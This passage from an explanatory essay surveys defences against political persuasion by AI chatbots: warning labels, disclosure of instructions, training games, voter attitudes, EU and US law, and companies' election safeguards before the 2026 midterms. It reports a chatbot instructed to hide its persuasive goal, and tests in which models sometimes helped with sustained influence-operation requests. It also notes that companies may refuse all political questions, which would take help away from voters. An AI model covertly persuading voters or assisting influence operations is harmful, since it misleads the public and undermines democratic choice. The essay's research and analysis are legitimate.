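A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. The conversation moved their opinions by only 6.3 points. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. But the order to hide the goal would make almost anyone suspicious, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the disclosure. Disclosure might protect people less against an honest campaign, whose instructions would contain nothing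 so damaging.

### Would the protection last?

In both experiments, participants read the warning just before the conversation and reported their opinions immediately after it. Neither experiment shows how people respond to a warning they see every day. ChatGPT already displays a line saying it can make mistakes, and many regular users have probably stopped noticing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their disclosure could lose its effect in the same way.

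It is also unclear who would deliver the warning. The company or campaign that runs the chatbot can show it during the conversation, but has the least reason to do so if it is trying to persuade people, and could lie about its instructions. An election office or a school has no motive to persuade, but its warning might reach people weeks before the conversation. Against stealth persuasion, a general warning from an independent source may be the only kind available, because the company won't disclose its instructions.

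Warnings may do less when a chatbot agrees with its user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Explicit warnings about this tendency made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective, but had only a limited effect on its influence. People may guard against someone who wants to change their mind but see no reason to guard against someone who agrees with them. If so, warnings would help more against a campaign's chatbot that tries to change voters' minds than against one that makes voters surer of what they already believe.

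### When the warning is an attack

A defence that makes people resist a misleading chatbot can also make them resist an accurate one. DiGiuseppe and Robison found the 28% loss of persuasiveness in an experiment where the chatbot was correcting mistakes. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among economists, for instance by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed ChatGPT to change their minds while staying truthful.

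Among people who read nothing beforehand, 34% abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22% of those who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a leading politician from the other side. People who saw this message wrote more in the conversation and argued harder, as party supporters tend to do when they think an opponent is talking to them.

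People who read the accusation also trusted AI slightly less in general and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. The neutral warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments had no clear effect on trust, so the partisan accusation may have done more harm to trust, but the studies differed in too many ways to be sure. Of the defences that researchers have tested, the accusation is the easiest to abuse, because a politician can make it for free and repeat it whenever a chatbot gives an inconvenient answer.

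None of these experiments directly compared true and false arguments, so it is unclear whether warnings help people judge a chatbot's claims or simply make them harder to persuade of anything.

### Teaching people how chatbots work

Training people might produce better judgement than warning them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a sentence, imitate model answers and then choose between replies to earn a reward. As they play, they see how training can produce biased or manipulative text. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

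Afterwards, the 274 participants met a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them without giving a good reason, or recommended a hotel. The game lowered the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42%, but with so few people, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

Among those who paid, players of the game gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no good cause ($43 against $61). If a larger study found the same pattern, it would suggest that training makes people more discerning as well as more suspicious. But none of the three situations was political, and the researchers tested people straight after the game. Training is also slow to spread, because schools have to find time for it and the adults who volunteer are probably already wary. Its advantage is that it doesn't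 depend on the cooperation of chatbot companies or governments.

### Public dislike of AI campaigning

Voters could also punish campaigns that use AI, which would give politicians a reason to hold back. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

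In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable than a human campaigner, more threatening to their freedom to form an opinion and less likely to do any good. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Most of these differences were between 0.3 and 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Yet people were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human campaigner.

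Participants in the study responded to an imagined encounter, and voters may react differently to a real text message. Even so, the results suggest that dislike of AI would protect voters mainly by making campaigns worry about their reputation. This protection works only if voters know that a campaign is using AI. It would do little to restrain a group with no reputation to lose, or a chatbot company that presents its answers as neutral.

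### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act has three sets of rules that could apply to political persuasion by chatbots:

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | a ban on manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | February 2025 |
| Transparency | telling people that they are talking to an AI | August 2026 |
| AI meant to influence elections | a risk assessment before the system goes on the market | December 2027 |

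The ban on manipulation carries the heaviest penalty, a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it applies only when four conditions are all met. Someone must sell or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

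The harm requirement probably excludes most political persuasion. The main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a voter who changes sides normally suffers none of them. Wider harm to society can make a case more serious, but the effect on individuals must also be significant. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing harm of this kind.

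A company that repeated the stealth-persuasion experiment on a whole electorate would be using a hidden technique but would change each person's opinion very little. The ban therefore seems to miss cases where these small changes decide a close election.

A chatbot that argues openly and accurately is also outside the ban, because the guidelines treat transparent persuasion as lawful. This is reasonable, since a law against persuading voters would outlaw campaigning. But the line between lawful persuasion and manipulation will be hard to draw in an election. The European Partnership for Democracy complains in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* that the guidelines give no concrete examples about elections.

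The rules on AI meant to influence elections fit political chatbots much better. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the Commission's draft guidelines cover chatbots that promote a candidate or policy, and tools that match voters with parties, whoever runs them. A general chatbot is exempt if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about the election. One without such safeguards might be covered, but the draft is unclear on this.

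These rules depend on what a system is meant to do. A campaign that builds a chatbot to win votes can hardly deny its purpose, but a company that secretly slanted a general chatbot would deny it, and regulators would have to find evidence of the instructions or training that caused the slant. The exemption also gives companies a reason to refuse all political questions. That would reduce the risk of slanted advice, but it would take help away from voters who know nothing about the candidates for a local court. Regulators would also have to decide which answers are neutral, and a government could abuse that power to favour its own side.

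The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU moved the deadline to December 2027, five years after ChatGPT was released.

### The gap in American law

American rules concentrate on deception about who is speaking. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls with artificial voices also covers AI-generated voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling came quickly because the law already existed, but it applies to phone calls, not to written conversations that users start with a chatbot.

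Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to influence a vote while misleading the voter about whether it is a bot. A clear label is enough to comply, but in the British experiment a label made no difference to persuasion. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots deals mainly with suicide and the protection of children, so it doesn't address political persuasion by labelled bots.

In July 2025, President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). The order, which named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI, came closer than any other federal measure that year to addressing the politics of chatbots. It doesn't regulate what a chatbot may say to the public, but it could still affect the chatbots the public uses, because a company that sells to the government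 may find it easier to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain two.

Like the printing contracts that state politicians once gave to friendly newspapers, the order is probably most dangerous to companies that rely heavily on government money. It also shows how easily a rule against bias can come to enforce the government's idea of balance, which is what made the Fairness Doctrine a useful weapon.

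A law that went further and restricted political arguments by chatbots would face a challenge on constitutional free-speech grounds. Requiring companies to disclose any instruction to favour a candidate would be easier to defend. The British experiment suggests that disclosure would protect voters better than a label, although somebody would still have to check that what the companies disclosed was true.

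### What the companies tested before the 2026 midterms

Companies can act faster than legislatures, and some published election policies months before Americans voted in November 2026. In April, Anthropic reported testing its models on 600 requests, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for help with campaign material. Including legitimate requests makes this a better test, because a chatbot that refused everything would fail half of it. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

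The results were worse when the company simulated longer attempts to get help with a coordinated influence operation, such as one using fake personas. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%, according to AI Productivity. An operator who kept trying could therefore expect to succeed sometimes, or could switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

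These tests measure whether users can misuse Claude, not whether Claude's own answers are slanted or correct. A model can follow its election policy almost perfectly and still give a voter the wrong deadline. Claude did poorly when Innovating for the Public Good checked its answers about voting.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to deal with this by relying on Democracy Works, a non-partisan group that compiles voting information. Claude showed users a banner linking to the group's website, while ChatGPT included the group's information in its answers. The second approach is probably more effective, because many people won't follow a link. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that its service was live across languages in the United States. That was two weeks before the election, and the deadline to register had already passed in many states.

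The companies were also under political pressure from both sides. In March, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked them to do more against deceptive election material, while critics on the right accused them of building models biased against conservatives, according to Tech Policy Press. A company might respond by making its chatbot more careful and even-handed, or by giving in to whichever side was in power.

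A company can also drop a voluntary policy as quickly as it adopted it. The broadcasters' code of 1939 was voluntary too, but stations that ignored it had reason to fear for their licences. No American law requires a chatbot company to have an election policy, or to keep one it has published.
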